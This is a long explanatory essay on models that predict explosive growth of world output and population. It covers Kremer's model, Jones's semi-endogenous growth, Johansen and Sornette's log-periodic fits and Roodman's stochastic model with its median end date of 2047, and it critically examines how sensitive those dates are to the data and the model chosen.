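In Kremer's simplest model, people stay at subsistence forever. In his fuller version, population responds to income gradually, and the feedback loop eventually stops on its own.

Suppose that population can grow by at most 2 percent a year. With α at two thirds, income per person stays constant only if population grows three times as fast as technology. When technology improves by a tenth of a percent a year, population can keep up by growing 0.3 percent. But technology improves faster as the population gets larger. Once it improves by more than two thirds of a percent a year, population would have to grow by more than 2 percent to keep income per person constant. Since it can't grow that fast, income per person starts to rise.

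Higher income then leads families to choose to have fewer children and spend more on each, because parents' time becomes more valuable and education more worthwhile. This is called the demographic transition. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Kremer stresses that population growth slows in his model because people are richer, not because of overcrowding or environmental collapse.

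The transition removes the end date even if ideas don't get any harder to find. Suppose φ = 1 and population keeps growing at a fixed rate. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so that growth rate rises exponentially, and output has the same double-exponential form as in Lee's model. If population levels off instead, technology grows at a constant rate. Nothing becomes infinite in finite time in either case, because the number of inventors no longer rises in step with what they produce.

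### Ideas that get harder to find

Even this is faster than what happened. With φ = 1, technology should have improved about twice as fast in 1990 as in 1950, because the population had more than doubled. The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1992 that productivity growth had been flat or falling since the war. He proposed that φ is below 1, so that a given number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage the further it has advanced:

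growth rate of A = g · P^ψ / A^(1−φ)

For this to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, this means

growth rate of A = ψ · n / (1−φ)

Economists call such models semi-endogenous. People inside the model produce the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which is usually set outside the model. A larger but constant number of researchers raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate.

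The rule also works for the distant past. Kremer looked for values of φ and ψ that give B = 1 in a world at subsistence and, in the modern world, 2 percent productivity growth with 1 percent population growth, and found φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. So a single rule for ideas can produce both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness if only the link from output to people changes. Davidson explains the two periods this way. He takes faster growth seriously because AI might be able to do researchers' work, so that more output could again lead to more inventors.

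But if ideas are hard enough to find, the loop may not have accelerated even at subsistence. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on American data for 1930 to 2015, that corresponds to φ = −2.1. With ψ = 1 and land's share at one third, Kremer's formula then gives B = −0.03, which means no acceleration. With land's share at one tenth, which Kremer also considers, B is 0.69. Modern research may be a poor guide to invention in the Bronze Age, but B is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows for ancient economies.

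In semi-endogenous models, steady growth also looks temporary. If the number of researchers stops growing (n = 0), growth fades away. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that the United States has grown well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because education rose, the economy used its people and capital better, and a larger share of the world's effort went into research. He attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth. The other sources can't last indefinitely, since, for example, the share of people in research can't exceed 100 percent.

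Roodman is less convinced that population growth explains the steady growth of American income per person. Population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate since 1820, averaging 1.7 percent a year. If Jones is right, the temporary sources of growth must have roughly offset this decline for a very long time. That is possible, especially since American firms can use ideas from everywhere, but the theory doesn't explain the coincidence.

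### Why steady growth has to come from outside

Roodman's theoretical model returns to the full loop and adds more inputs. Output depends on technology, capital, population and education, with natural resources fixed. Each of these four inputs grows when people invest part of output in it, and shrinks through wear, death or forgetting. The state of technology can also make investment in an input more or less effective. Roodman uses this to represent the demographic transition, by letting better technology discourage births and encourage education.

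A simplified version shows why such a model rarely settles into steady growth. Suppose that output determines both capital and population, and that doubling both doubles output if technology doesn't change. Capital can grow at a constant rate only if the ratio of output to capital is constant, so capital must grow exactly as fast as output, and so must population. But if both grow that fast, they account for all of output's growth, which means technology isn't improving. Part of output is also invested in technology, however, and that investment grows with output. Technology therefore improves, and output grows faster than capital and population. They then speed up as well, and the growth rate keeps rising.

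Roodman proves the general result with matrices. When every input depends on output, output cannot grow at a constant positive rate except under special combinations of the parameters that he considers unrealistic. Output can stay constant, but under plausible parameter values a small push away from that level leads to either decline or explosion.

The standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, avoids this by taking the growth of technology and labour as given. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year, the workforce grows by 1 percent, and labour's share of production is two thirds. Capital adjusts until it grows as fast as output, and output growth g_Y has to satisfy

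g_Y = 1% + (1/3) · g_Y + (2/3) · 1%

The solution is growth of 2.5 percent a year from any starting point. This figure follows from two rates that the economist sets outside the model, and the model does not explain why they should be constant.

This is a fair criticism of treating steady growth as a law of economics, but a weaker argument for expecting explosive growth. Since the demographic transition, greater output has not led to more births, so it is reasonable today to treat population as set outside the model. A semi-endogenous model does this, and it predicts that growth will slow if population stops growing. Neither approach gives a good reason to expect 3 percent growth forever.

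Roodman ran his model twice from almost the same starting point. Population began at 1 in both runs, and the other three inputs began at 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy barely changed for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, because Roodman had chosen the starting value to produce that date. The second, with those three inputs only 0.3 percent smaller, never took off and gradually shrank. In a further run, natural resources renewed themselves slowly but economic activity used them up. Output again began to explode, but then resources ran down and output fell to zero.

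Historians can't measure the economy of 10,000 BCE to within 0.3 percent, so a model like this can't predict a date. However, Roodman found that when the inputs explode, they all do so at the same moment, and that near this moment the growth of each approximately follows a power law in its own size. He therefore replaced the system with a single equation for world output and used random shocks to represent everything the equation leaves out.

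## How do fits to world output arrive at about 2050?

Roodman's single equation gives a median end date of 2047. In 2001, Johansen and Sornette had already estimated 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. The two studies used different equations and got their dates mostly from different data, even though the dates are close enough that they seem to support each other.

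### Waves on top of the power law

Johansen and Sornette worked at the Institute of Geophysics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had previously studied how materials break and how stock markets crash. They used United Nations estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1998, the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world GDP for the same period, and six share-price indices. The longest index, the American Dow Jones, goes back to 1790.

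A plain power law with a free end date had given 2078 for population. It gave 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P, another American index. Johansen and Sornette considered these dates unreliable because the data fluctuate widely around the curve. They suspected that the fluctuations had a pattern of their own, so they added one to the equation. If x is the number of years left until the end date T, their formula for population is

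N = a + b · x^(−m) + c · x^(−m) · cos(ω · ln x + φ)

The first two terms are a constant and a power law, with m equal to 1/B. The last term adds a wave whose height is 5 to 10 percent of the power law.

The wave depends on the logarithm of the time left, x, so it repeats each time x shrinks by a fixed factor, e^(2π/ω). In the best fit ω is 6.3, which makes the factor 2.7. If one crest comes 1,000 years before the end date, T, the next three come about 370, 136 and 50 years before it. The waves keep getting shorter, with infinitely many before T, in a pattern physicists call log-periodic.

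The wave comes from giving the power law a complex exponent, since the real part of x^(−m+iω) is x^(−m) · cos(ω · ln x). A plain power law keeps its shape when the time left is multiplied by any factor, but with a complex exponent the curve keeps its shape only when that factor is a whole-number power of 2.7. Johansen and Sornette argue by analogy, pointing to such waves in materials close to breaking and in share prices before a crash. They don't derive the waves from a model of how populations grow.

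Adding the waves reduces the typical error from 111 million people to 30 million and moves the end date from 2078 to 2056. If the errors of the plain power law were independent noise, three more parameters would reduce the typical error by only about a tenth, so the waves follow a pattern in the data.

The waves in these fits partly follow the slowdown after 1970. Without its wave, a power law with the fitted m of 1.39 and an end date of 2056 gives population growth of 2.4 percent a year in 1998, when the actual rate was below 1.4 percent. The wave has to make up the difference, so in the fit the slowdown is a temporary downswing with faster growth to follow. That faster growth didn't come, and even at the bottom of a wave, the fitted curve gives more than 11 billion people in 2023, when the count was 8.06 billion.

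Johansen and Sornette argued that friction and the Earth's finite size would round off the curve near the end date, before the population reached infinity, and that the slowdown showed this had begun. The growth rate had peaked about 80 years before the end date, which they considered close because it was only 4 percent of the period they studied. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their fit, which uses data from after 1970 to determine the date. If the rounding-off began in 1970, those data no longer belong to the curve.

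The formula also has seven adjustable numbers, and the population series has only 18 points. Johansen and Sornette argue that the important numbers are T, m and ω, because a computer can calculate a, b and c directly from the others and φ only sets a unit of time. That makes the search easier, but all seven are still fitted to the data. The whole record contains only about three and a half waves. Johansen and Sornette also found a second solution, with a somewhat worse fit, that ends in 2079.

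As a further check, they subtracted the power law and looked for a regular wave in what remained. They found one with a frequency between 5.1 and 6.1, close to the fitted ω. But they took that power law from the fit that already included the waves, so this isn't independent evidence of them.

Other researchers have tested the same kind of formula for predicting stock market crashes. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) found that the errors depend strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. The end date is one of the parameters the data constrain poorly. Even with artificial data that imitated the Hong Kong crash of 1987, the date was only borderline predictable. They also concluded that the usual methods probably give too narrow a range for the date. *Note on log-periodic description of 2008 financial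 crash* (2010) adds that the search for the best values of the seven parameters can get stuck before finding them.

### Where the ten years come from

The ± 10 in 2052 ± 10 is a range of results, not a standard error. Johansen and Sornette repeated the population fit on eight versions of the same series, leaving out a few points at one end or adding one point. The last column below shows the time from the final observation to the fitted end date.

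| Years covered | End date | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 0–1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 0–1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 0–1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 0–1999 | 2062 | 62 |
| 1000–1998 | 2053 | 55 |
| 1250–1998 | 2059 | 61 |
| 1500–1998 | 2058 | 60 |

The estimate excludes the series that stops in 1970 because its result differed too much from the others. The remaining dates run from 2043 to 2062, or 2052 give or take ten years. The eight series share most of their points, so their agreement is little help in judging how far off the date could be.

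The first five rows are more informative. As the data were extended from 1970 to 1999, the end date moved 28 years later, so it remained about as far away as before. If the population had been following the curve, each fit would have given roughly the same date. We would expect the date to recede once growth stops accelerating, because for a given B, the growth rate determines the number of years left. A quantity that grows at a constant rate therefore always seems equally far from its end date.

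### The economic half of the result

The economic date comes from the Dow Jones. Johansen and Sornette fitted about 2,500 monthly values with a longer, nine-parameter formula in which the frequency of the waves can drift. Many combinations of parameters fitted about equally well, so they accepted only fits whose parameters resembled those they had found for earlier crashes. Five fits passed. The best one ends in 2053. The next two end in 2046 and 2067, with errors less than 0.3 percent larger. The last two fit clearly worse and end in 2007 and 2009.

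This date also means something different from the population date. In the formula for the Dow Jones, the index reaches about 80 billion points at the end date, compared with 11,000 at the start of 2000, and only its rate of increase becomes infinite.

Johansen and Sornette took the logarithm of the index before fitting it, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. But inflation still adds to the slope of the logarithm, and if the inflation rate rises, share prices will seem to accelerate even when their real value doesn't.

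Johansen and Sornette plotted world GDP using end dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060, rather than estimating a date from the GDP data, and found the power law quite satisfactory. They again used the logarithm, so this law differs from the one in the other fits to output. If the logarithm of output is proportional to 1/(T − t), the growth rate is proportional to the *square* of that logarithm. The square of the logarithm increases more slowly with output than any positive power of output does, but still fast enough to give an end date.

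So 2052 ± 10 is really a result for population, and the best fit to one country's share prices ends at nearly the same time. Johansen and Sornette had a theoretical reason to expect a shared date, because in their model, as in Roodman's model with several inputs, population, capital and technology all become infinite at the same moment. Technology and capital can even produce an end date together when neither would do so alone. If population is fixed, and new technology depends on existing technology with exponent θ and on capital with exponent η, then technology alone has an end date only if θ is above 1, but technology and capital together have one if θ + η is above 1. This explains why any end dates should coincide, but not when they should occur.

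They also mention a study by Nottale, Chaline and Grou, who fitted log-periodic waves to the dates of 14 economic crises in Western history, from the Neolithic to 1975. The fit gave an end date of 2080 ± 30, a range that includes 2052. However, the intervals between the crises shrink by a factor of 1.32 each time, while the waves in population shrink by a factor of 2.7, so the two patterns differ.

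### Growth with random shocks

Roodman treated departures from the curve as random. He hoped this would soften the prediction of infinite output from inevitable to possible. He wrote his technical paper in June 2020, using data through 2019, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

In his model, Y is gross world product (GWP) in billions of 1990 dollars. Over a very short time dt it changes by

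dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the power law, and it represents growth from investing part of output. The second term changes output by a fixed percentage a year. If δ is negative, the second term represents depreciation, and in a very small economy it can outweigh the first term, so output tends to shrink towards zero.

The last term contains the shocks. The constant σ sets their overall size, and dW is a step in a Wiener process, or continuous random walk. The steps are independent and average zero, and the variance of their sum grows in proportion to time, so a typical shock over a century is about ten times as large as one over a year. Because the shocks act at every instant, the same equation can describe a gap of 5,000 years and a gap of ten.

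The square root makes the shocks proportional to Y^(1+B/2), the geometric mean of the Y^(1+B) in the first term and the Y in the second. As the economy grows, the shocks get larger as a percentage of output but smaller relative to the growth rate. Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable; he did not infer it from history.

### How infinity becomes zero

The solution uses the same change of variable as the equation without shocks. Instead of Y, we follow

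X = Y^(−B)

As before, X reaches zero when output becomes infinite. The ordinary chain rule needs an extra term when a quantity moves randomly, which the mathematician Kiyosi Itô worked out in the middle of the twentieth century. With that term, the equation becomes

dX = (−sB − δB · X + ½σ²B(B+1)) dt + σB · √X dW

The first part, −sB, is the steady leak from the tank in the opening section. Since δ is negative in the fit, −δB · X is positive and slowly refills the tank. Itô's term also slows the leak, by about 11 percent in the preferred fit. The shocks now depend only on the square root of X. The equation for X has this simple form only because of the particular power of Y in the original equation's noise term.

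William Feller studied this equation in 1951, and economists later used it to model interest rates. For any starting value of X, the solution gives the exact probability of every later value, including the probability that X has reached zero. In the version that fits the data best, X stays at zero once it gets there, so an economy that becomes infinite remains infinite.

The same B governs both growth and shocks, so Roodman could not estimate separately how the size of the shocks changes as the economy grows. He warns that the model may misjudge how random history has been.

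### Scoring one step at a time

Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method. Given a set of parameters and the recorded output at one date, the model produces a probability distribution for output at the next date. The likelihood is the product, over all the steps, of the distribution's height at the recorded value. A computer searches for the parameters that maximize it.

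For example, recorded output was $397 billion in 1700 and $741 billion in 1820. Given the 1700 figure, the model with the parameters that best fit the whole record predicts output of about $640 billion in 1820, with roughly a two-in-three chance that it lies between $480 billion and $920 billion. The recorded value is well within that range, so the step gets a good score. A much smaller s would shift the whole distribution down, giving the same observation a bad score.

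The next step starts from the recorded $741 billion, not the predicted $640 billion. Roodman also gave the most ancient observations about a third the weight of modern ones, because they are much less certain.

He tested maximum likelihood on artificial histories that he generated from the model with a known B. The estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the growth-rate regression that Kremer had used. Maximum likelihood is therefore much more precise when the model is correct, but this test can't show whether real history follows the model.

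### The preferred fit

Roodman's preferred fit covers 10,000 BCE to 2019 with 36 observations, 21 of them from before 1500. The first observation has none before it, so there are 35 steps to score. After 1950 he used one observation every ten years, plus 2019, although yearly figures exist. The yearly figures include short booms and slumps from which the economy soon returns to its trend, and he thought that these could bias B downwards. He only mildly prefers this version to his others.

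| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| s | 0.000147 | 0.000058 |
| δ (per year) | −0.000034 | 0.000127 |
| σ | 0.0046 | 0.0009 |
| Median end date | 2047 | 8 years |

Since Y is in billions of dollars, s is the yearly growth rate, before depreciation, of an economy that produces $1 billion. That rate is about 0.015 percent. At 2019 output, the same term gives growth of 7.1 percent.

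The estimate of δ means that depreciation reduces output by about 0.003 percent a year. At that rate, output would take some 20,000 years to halve. The standard error is almost four times as large as the estimate, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Roodman says a similar value, estimated from a longer series, would be implausibly low for buildings or skills but could make sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

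We can calculate the date from X, which fell from about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to 0.00206 in 2019. With these parameters, X now falls by about 0.000072 a year on average, so it would reach zero about 28 years after 2019, in 2047. The calculation uses the level of output in 2019 but not the growth rate in the years just before.

The fitted shocks are clearly too large for recent decades. Their standard deviation for 2019 is about 10 percentage points of annual growth, while annual growth in Roodman's figures has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent since 1950. Roodman warned about this kind of error, because the formula forces the shocks to become larger, as a share of output, when the economy grows.

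The agreement with Johansen and Sornette is partly a coincidence. Their date of 2052 is for population, while the Roodman date it matches is for output. For population, Roodman's model gives 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, which is more than a century later than theirs.

### What the eight years measure

The standard error of 8 years on the 2047 date measures how precisely the data determine the median, the date by which output has reached infinity in half of the simulated futures. It does not mean that the explosion will probably come between 2039 and 2055. Roodman gives the 95 percent range for the median as 16 years either way, or 2031 to 2063.

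If historians found thousands more reliable observations, the standard error of the median would shrink towards zero, but the future would still be random. Half of the simulated futures would still end before the median date and half after it, some by many years.

The formula for the median in Roodman's paper also gives the spread of these futures if we put in probabilities other than one half. With the parameters fixed at their best estimates, the results are:

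| Share of futures that have reached infinity | Date |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2039 |
| 25% | 2043 |
| 50% | 2047 |
| 75% | 2051 |
| 95% | 2059 |

Nine out of ten futures therefore end within about ten years of 2047. Allowing for uncertainty in the median widens the range to roughly 16 years on either side.

This is narrow for a model with such large shocks. X has less than 0.3 percent of its original distance left to fall, so the shocks have little time to change the date. But starting from 10,000 BCE, the median end date is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Among 20 simulated histories that Roodman plotted, one becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, and others are still finite in 5000 CE.

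All these ranges assume that the equation is correct. Roodman notes that his simulations account for random shocks and uncertainty about the parameters, but not for uncertainty about the structure of the model. Someone who thinks there is a fair chance that growth will stop following a power law should have a much wider range and assign some probability to no explosion.

### One chance in 10^69

The randomness did not soften the prediction as Roodman had hoped. Starting from 2019 output, the preferred fit gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never becomes infinite.

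In this model, an economy can avoid infinity only if random shocks shrink it until depreciation outweighs growth. In the preferred fit, that happens when output falls below $69 million a year, which is what about 170,000 people produce at Roodman's subsistence income of $400 each. The world economy of 2019 was about a million times larger. The probability of 10^−69 is so small because it is roughly the chance that shocks will shrink the economy by that factor before it explodes.

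The model allows no other outcome. Output can't level off at a high value, and falling birth rates or scarce resources can't stop the growth rate from depending on size. The 10^−69 probability assumes that the model is right, so it shouldn't make anyone confident that growth will explode. Even a one percent chance that the model is wrong about the future would matter far more.

Roodman did test one alternative, in which s is zero and the economy grows or shrinks exponentially with random shocks. It was rejected decisively, with a test statistic of 61.7, when anything above 3.8 is significant at the 5 percent level. This is good evidence that growth has accelerated over the whole period, but not a test of whether the acceleration leads to infinity.

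Some accelerating curves, such as those in Lee's model, have no end date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, finds that only a narrow range of equations has such solutions. Roodman's model can't produce acceleration without an end date. Its growth keeps accelerating only if B is above zero, and then there is a chance of an infinite outcome. So any fit of the model that shows lasting acceleration also gives an end date.

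### The middle of the simulated histories

Roodman also compared the actual record with 10,000 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. Most of the observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This shows that a single equation with four parameters can produce a history much like ours, from small farming populations to the modern economy.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the date, because Roodman chose the parameters to fit this same record rather than forecasting it. The 36 observations are also not independent, since a history near the middle in 1000 BCE will usually still be near it in 500 BCE.

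The band is also very wide by the end of the period. With the best-fit parameters, about 57 percent of the histories that start in 10,000 BCE have become infinite by 2019. The 40th percentile for that year is only about $2 trillion, less than the world produced in 1913, so the band between the 40th and 60th percentiles runs from $2 trillion to infinity. The actual output of $74 trillion falls inside it, at about the 42nd percentile, but almost any other output that the twentieth century could have led to would also fall inside it.

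In a stricter test, Roodman calculated each observation's percentile in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there should be no relation between one percentile and the next. If most of them lay between 40 and 60, the model's shocks would be too large.

The preferred fit passes the test for an even spread of percentiles, though Roodman cautions that this may only be because there are few observations. It fails the test for independence, since a correct model would produce such a strong relation between neighbouring percentiles only about 7 times in 1,000. The percentiles are high from 1820 to 1913 and low since 1960. The standard error of 8 years assumes that each shock is independent of the one before, so these runs are a reason to think it understates even the uncertainty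 of the median.

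## How far does the date move when the model changes?

The date of 2047 comes from one of four main fits that Roodman made to the history of world output. He started the series in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and for the years after 1950 he used either all the yearly figures or one per decade plus 2019. He also stopped his preferred series in 2000 to compare it with another set of figures that ends that year. He applied the same random-growth model to population and to output per person.

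| Series | Years | Figures after 1950 | B | Median end date | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 1 million BCE–2019 | yearly | 0.518 | 2060 | 9 |
| World output | 1 million BCE–2019 | ten-yearly | 0.630 | 2041 | 7 |
| World output | 10,000 BCE–2019 | yearly | 0.429 | 2073 | 14 |
| World output (preferred) | 10,000 BCE–2019 | ten-yearly | 0.552 | 2047 | 8 |
| World output | 10,000 BCE–2000 | ten-yearly | 0.595 | 2031 | not given |
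| World population | 10,000 BCE–2019 | ten-yearly | 0.558 | 2175 | 48 |
| World output per person | 10,000 BCE–2019 | ten-yearly | 1.699 | 2028 | 5 |
| French output per person | 10,000 BCE–2019 | ten-yearly | 0.945 | 2065 | 43 |

The date depends on which version of the model we choose, ranging from 2041 to 2073 across the first four rows. All four versions give evidence that growth has accelerated over the whole record, since B is well above zero in each and each fits the data decisively better than exponential growth.

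The time left before the predicted date depends on B and on the fitted curve's growth rate. At 2019 output, the curves fitted to the ten-yearly figures grow by 8.5 percent a year if the data start in 1 million BCE and 7.1 percent if they start in 10,000 BCE. The curves fitted to the yearly figures grow by 5.0 and 4.4 percent. Actual output grew by 2.9 percent that year.

### Yearly figures or one per decade

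Switching from ten-yearly to yearly figures delays the predicted date by 19 years if the series starts in 1 million BCE, and by 26 years if it starts in 10,000 BCE. The yearly figures only fill in the gaps between the ten-yearly ones. If the model were correct, adding them would do no harm, because the same equation predicts growth over one year and over ten. The extra observations would then add information without counting the postwar period several times.

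Using yearly figures does, however, increase the share of the data that comes from after 1950. In the series from 10,000 BCE, 7 of the 35 steps come after 1950 when Roodman uses ten-yearly figures, compared with 69 of 97 when he uses yearly ones. Anything unusual about short-term growth since 1950 can therefore have a large effect on the yearly fits.

Roodman suspects that booms and slumps lower the estimate of B. In his model, future growth depends only on the current level of output, not on how the economy got there. Suppose instead that output follows a trend that rises from 100 this year to 103 next year. If a boom has lifted output to 102, returning to the trend means growth of only 1 percent. If a slump has lowered it to 98, returning to the trend means growth of 5 percent. Higher output then comes before slower growth, so the fit understates how much size speeds up growth. A deviation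 of 2 percent hardly matters over ten years, so these short cycles appear only in the yearly figures. Output is largest in those figures, so the cycles flatten the upper end of the fitted relation and lower B.

The size of the shocks probably lowers B as well. In Roodman's equation, shocks as a share of output are proportional to Y^(B/2), so a higher B makes them grow more as the economy gets larger. Yearly growth since 1950 has had a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points, and 69 yearly steps are much stronger evidence of this than 7 longer ones. Fitting both the large shocks in ancient economies and the small ones today requires a lower B. The yearly fit from 10,000 BCE still gives shocks of about 4.6 percentage points for 2019, about three times the observed size, while the preferred fit gives 10.

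There is a reasonable case for the ten-yearly figures, because both yearly fits fail Roodman's two tests of whether observations fall where the model predicts, while the ten-yearly fits fail only the test for independence. But the yearly fits imply growth closer to the actual rate in 2019, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their later dates as a product of the business cycle. Those dates may be later partly because growth hasn't accelerated since 1950.

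### The first year

Including the figures for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE raises B and makes the predicted date earlier, by 13 years with yearly data and by 6 with ten-yearly data. These three observations have such a large effect because they are so far from the others. In Roodman's series, output took 700,000 years to grow from $50 million to $400 million, or about 0.0003 percent a year. From 10,000 to 5000 BCE it grew by about 0.005 percent a year, some 16 times as fast. Output in 10,000 BCE was 32 times as large as in 1 million BCE. With B = 0.55, an economy 32 times as large should grow only 7 times as fast, so fitting the earliest figures requires a steeper relation between size and growth, which means a higher B.

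Roodman leaves them out mainly because of language. He dates its origin to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and argues that it let people share ideas far faster than any animal could before. If growth depends on sharing ideas, there is little reason to expect B and s to be the same before and after that change.

The longer fits also make it hard to explain how civilization arose. In the yearly fit from 1 million BCE, an economy that produces less than $77 million a year tends to shrink, and the record starts at $50 million. The model gives such an economy a 98 percent chance of never taking off. Roodman plotted 99 simulated histories from this fit, and only one took off.

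Roodman considers two explanations. Humanity may have been extremely lucky, which shouldn't surprise us, because in the other histories nobody would be around to study economic growth. Or the model may be missing something important, and he thinks it surely is. A single equation for output can't represent how population growth kept incomes near subsistence, and he thinks this omission makes his simulated economies too unstable.

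If the yearly series starts in 10,000 BCE instead, the chance of never taking off falls from 98 to 15 percent. With figures for every ten years, it falls from 61 percent to about one in six billion. The choice of first year therefore greatly changes how likely our own history is under the model, but it moves the end date by at most 13 years.

The variants also differ in what they imply about research. Roodman converts B into a measure that is positive if a given investment improves technology more as technology advances, and negative if it improves technology less. The measure is 0.47 for the ten-yearly series from 1 million BCE, 0.20 in the preferred fit and −0.31 for the yearly series from 10,000 BCE, with standard errors between 0.13 and 0.20. Roodman concludes that there is no clear trend over the long run, which seems right because the choice of data can change the sign.

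### The last year

When Roodman stopped the preferred series in 2000, the median end date was 2031. Nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047.

Most of this shift would have happened without any change in the fitted parameters. If output followed a smooth power law with B = 0.595 and an end date of 2031, it would nearly quintuple between 2000 and 2019. Actual output only doubled. The time left is proportional to Y^(−B), so doubling output cuts the 31 years left in 2000 to about 20.5. Counted from 2019, that puts the end date at about 2040. Refitting the model with the new data lowers B to 0.552 and adds another seven years.

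The predicted date keeps moving later whenever the economy grows more slowly than the curve. In 2019, the end date in the preferred fit was 28 years away. A year of 3 percent growth shortens that time by 28 × 0.552 × 0.03, or slightly less than half a year. Since a year has passed, the end date moves more than half a year later.

Since an older fit by Korotayev and Malkov, the predicted end date has moved later almost as fast as the data have been extended. Their curve with B = 0.5 used data up to 1973 and ended in 2006, 33 years after its last observation. Roodman's preferred series runs to 2019 and gives a date of 2047, 28 years after its last observation. The last observation therefore moved forward by 46 years and the end date by 41. Roodman's shortened series gives a similar gap, with a date 31 years after its last observation. The comparison is rough, because Korotayev and Malkov fitted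 levels and Roodman fitted one step at a time.

New data can move the predicted date earlier or later. Roodman also refitted the model for each observation using only the earlier ones, then checked where that observation fell in the predicted range. During the first century of the Industrial Revolution, output was near the top of the range, so adding each new figure would have tended to move the date earlier. Since 1960, output has been low in the range, so new figures have tended to move the date later.

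### Population instead of output

The fits to population and output have almost the same B, 0.558 and 0.552, but their end dates are 128 years apart because the curves grow at different rates. At the 2019 values, the population curve grows by 1.2 percent a year and the output curve by 7.1 percent. With the same B, growth that is six times slower puts the end date about six times further away.

Roodman attributes the later date for population to the worldwide fall in births. The population curve is also much closer to recent growth, which was 1.1 percent in 2019. In this respect 2175 is better supported than 2047, although Roodman considers his equation less suitable for population because it treats people as the only thing that produces more people and leaves out the food and other goods that sustain them.

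The gap fits the theory poorly because, in Roodman's model with several inputs, output and population become infinite at the same moment. The two dates differ by more than two and a half times their combined standard error, if we treat the errors as independent.

Other researchers who fit the two series separately also find that the output curve becomes infinite first. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), the hyperbola for GDP becomes infinite in 1979 and the one for population in 2045. According to the paper, income per person, which is output divided by population, rises without limit if output becomes infinite first and falls to zero if population does.

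A model can also link population and GDP so that both must become infinite at the same date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) assumes that the growth rate of GDP is proportional to population. If population follows C/(T − t), the growth rate of GDP is p/(T − t) for some constant p, so GDP is proportional to 1/(T − t)^p and also becomes infinite at T. In the paper's data, GDP follows this curve with p = 2, which corresponds to B = 0.5, while population has B = 1.

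These are the same exponents that Korotayev and Malkov found to fit best. With B = 0.5 for output and B = 1 for population, their separate fits gave dates of 2006 and 2014, only eight years apart. With B = 1 for both, the gap was 27 years. So part of the disagreement between population and output comes from using the same exponent for both. But this doesn't explain the gap in Roodman's results, because he estimated each exponent from the data.

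### Where the model fails

Roodman also fitted output per person, for the world and for France. He chose France because it has been close to the most advanced economies in both Roman and modern times and has good records from 1280 onward. France's figures for 10,000 and 5000 BCE are the world averages.

World output per person rose from $400 in 10,000 BCE to only $712 in 1820, then reached $9,663 by 2019. A single power law needs a large B to produce such a sudden rise, and the estimate is 1.70. But a curve that accelerates so sharply is unlikely to stay low for nearly 12,000 years. In simulations that start from the value for 10,000 BCE, output per person becomes infinite by 6822 BCE in half of the runs. The corresponding date for France is 6674 BCE, and both dates are before the invention of writing.

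The equation is poorly suited to income per person. People can invest part of their output in machines, schools or research, which later raises output, but income per person is output divided by population and can't be invested in the same sense. When population responds to output, as it did for most of history, a model needs to track the two separately.

Starting from 2019 instead, the fit to world output per person gives a median end date of 2028, with a standard error of 5 years, the smallest in the table. The same model otherwise puts the median end date in the Stone Age. At the 2019 level of output per person, the fitted curve also grows by 7.6 percent a year, while actual growth was 1.8 percent. We have no good reason to accept the equation, although the date may be precise if we do.

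### Least squares or maximum likelihood

The estimation method also affects the date. Kremer used least squares on growth rates, and Roodman used maximum likelihood. In an accelerating model, a good harvest or a useful invention makes an economy larger, and the larger economy then grows faster. These gains compound, so over a long interval a few possible histories end up far ahead of the rest. Least squares works best when errors are roughly symmetrical and extreme ones are rare, so it can give too much weight to a period of unusually fast growth. Maximum likelihood accounts for how shocks compound and allows for such extremes.

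Maximum likelihood estimated B more precisely than least squares in Roodman's test on artificial histories, with a scatter of 0.05 compared with 0.136. The least-squares estimates were also too high by 0.019 on average, while the average error with maximum likelihood was close to zero. Each history began with output of $1.6 billion and ran for 25,000 years or until output reached $100 trillion. Roodman took 36 observations from each, spaced like the real ones.

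Roodman discarded histories in which output ended lower than it began, because both methods tended to break down on them. The test therefore compares the methods only for economies that grew.

For population, Kremer's B of 1.03 is nearly twice Roodman's 0.558. At growth of 1.1 percent a year, a curve with Kremer's exponent has 88 years left and one with Roodman's has 163. It is tempting to blame least squares for this gap, but the simulations suggest otherwise. The difference of 0.47 is more than three times the scatter of the least-squares estimates and about 25 times their average error. (The simulations were of output, so they are only a rough guide to population.)

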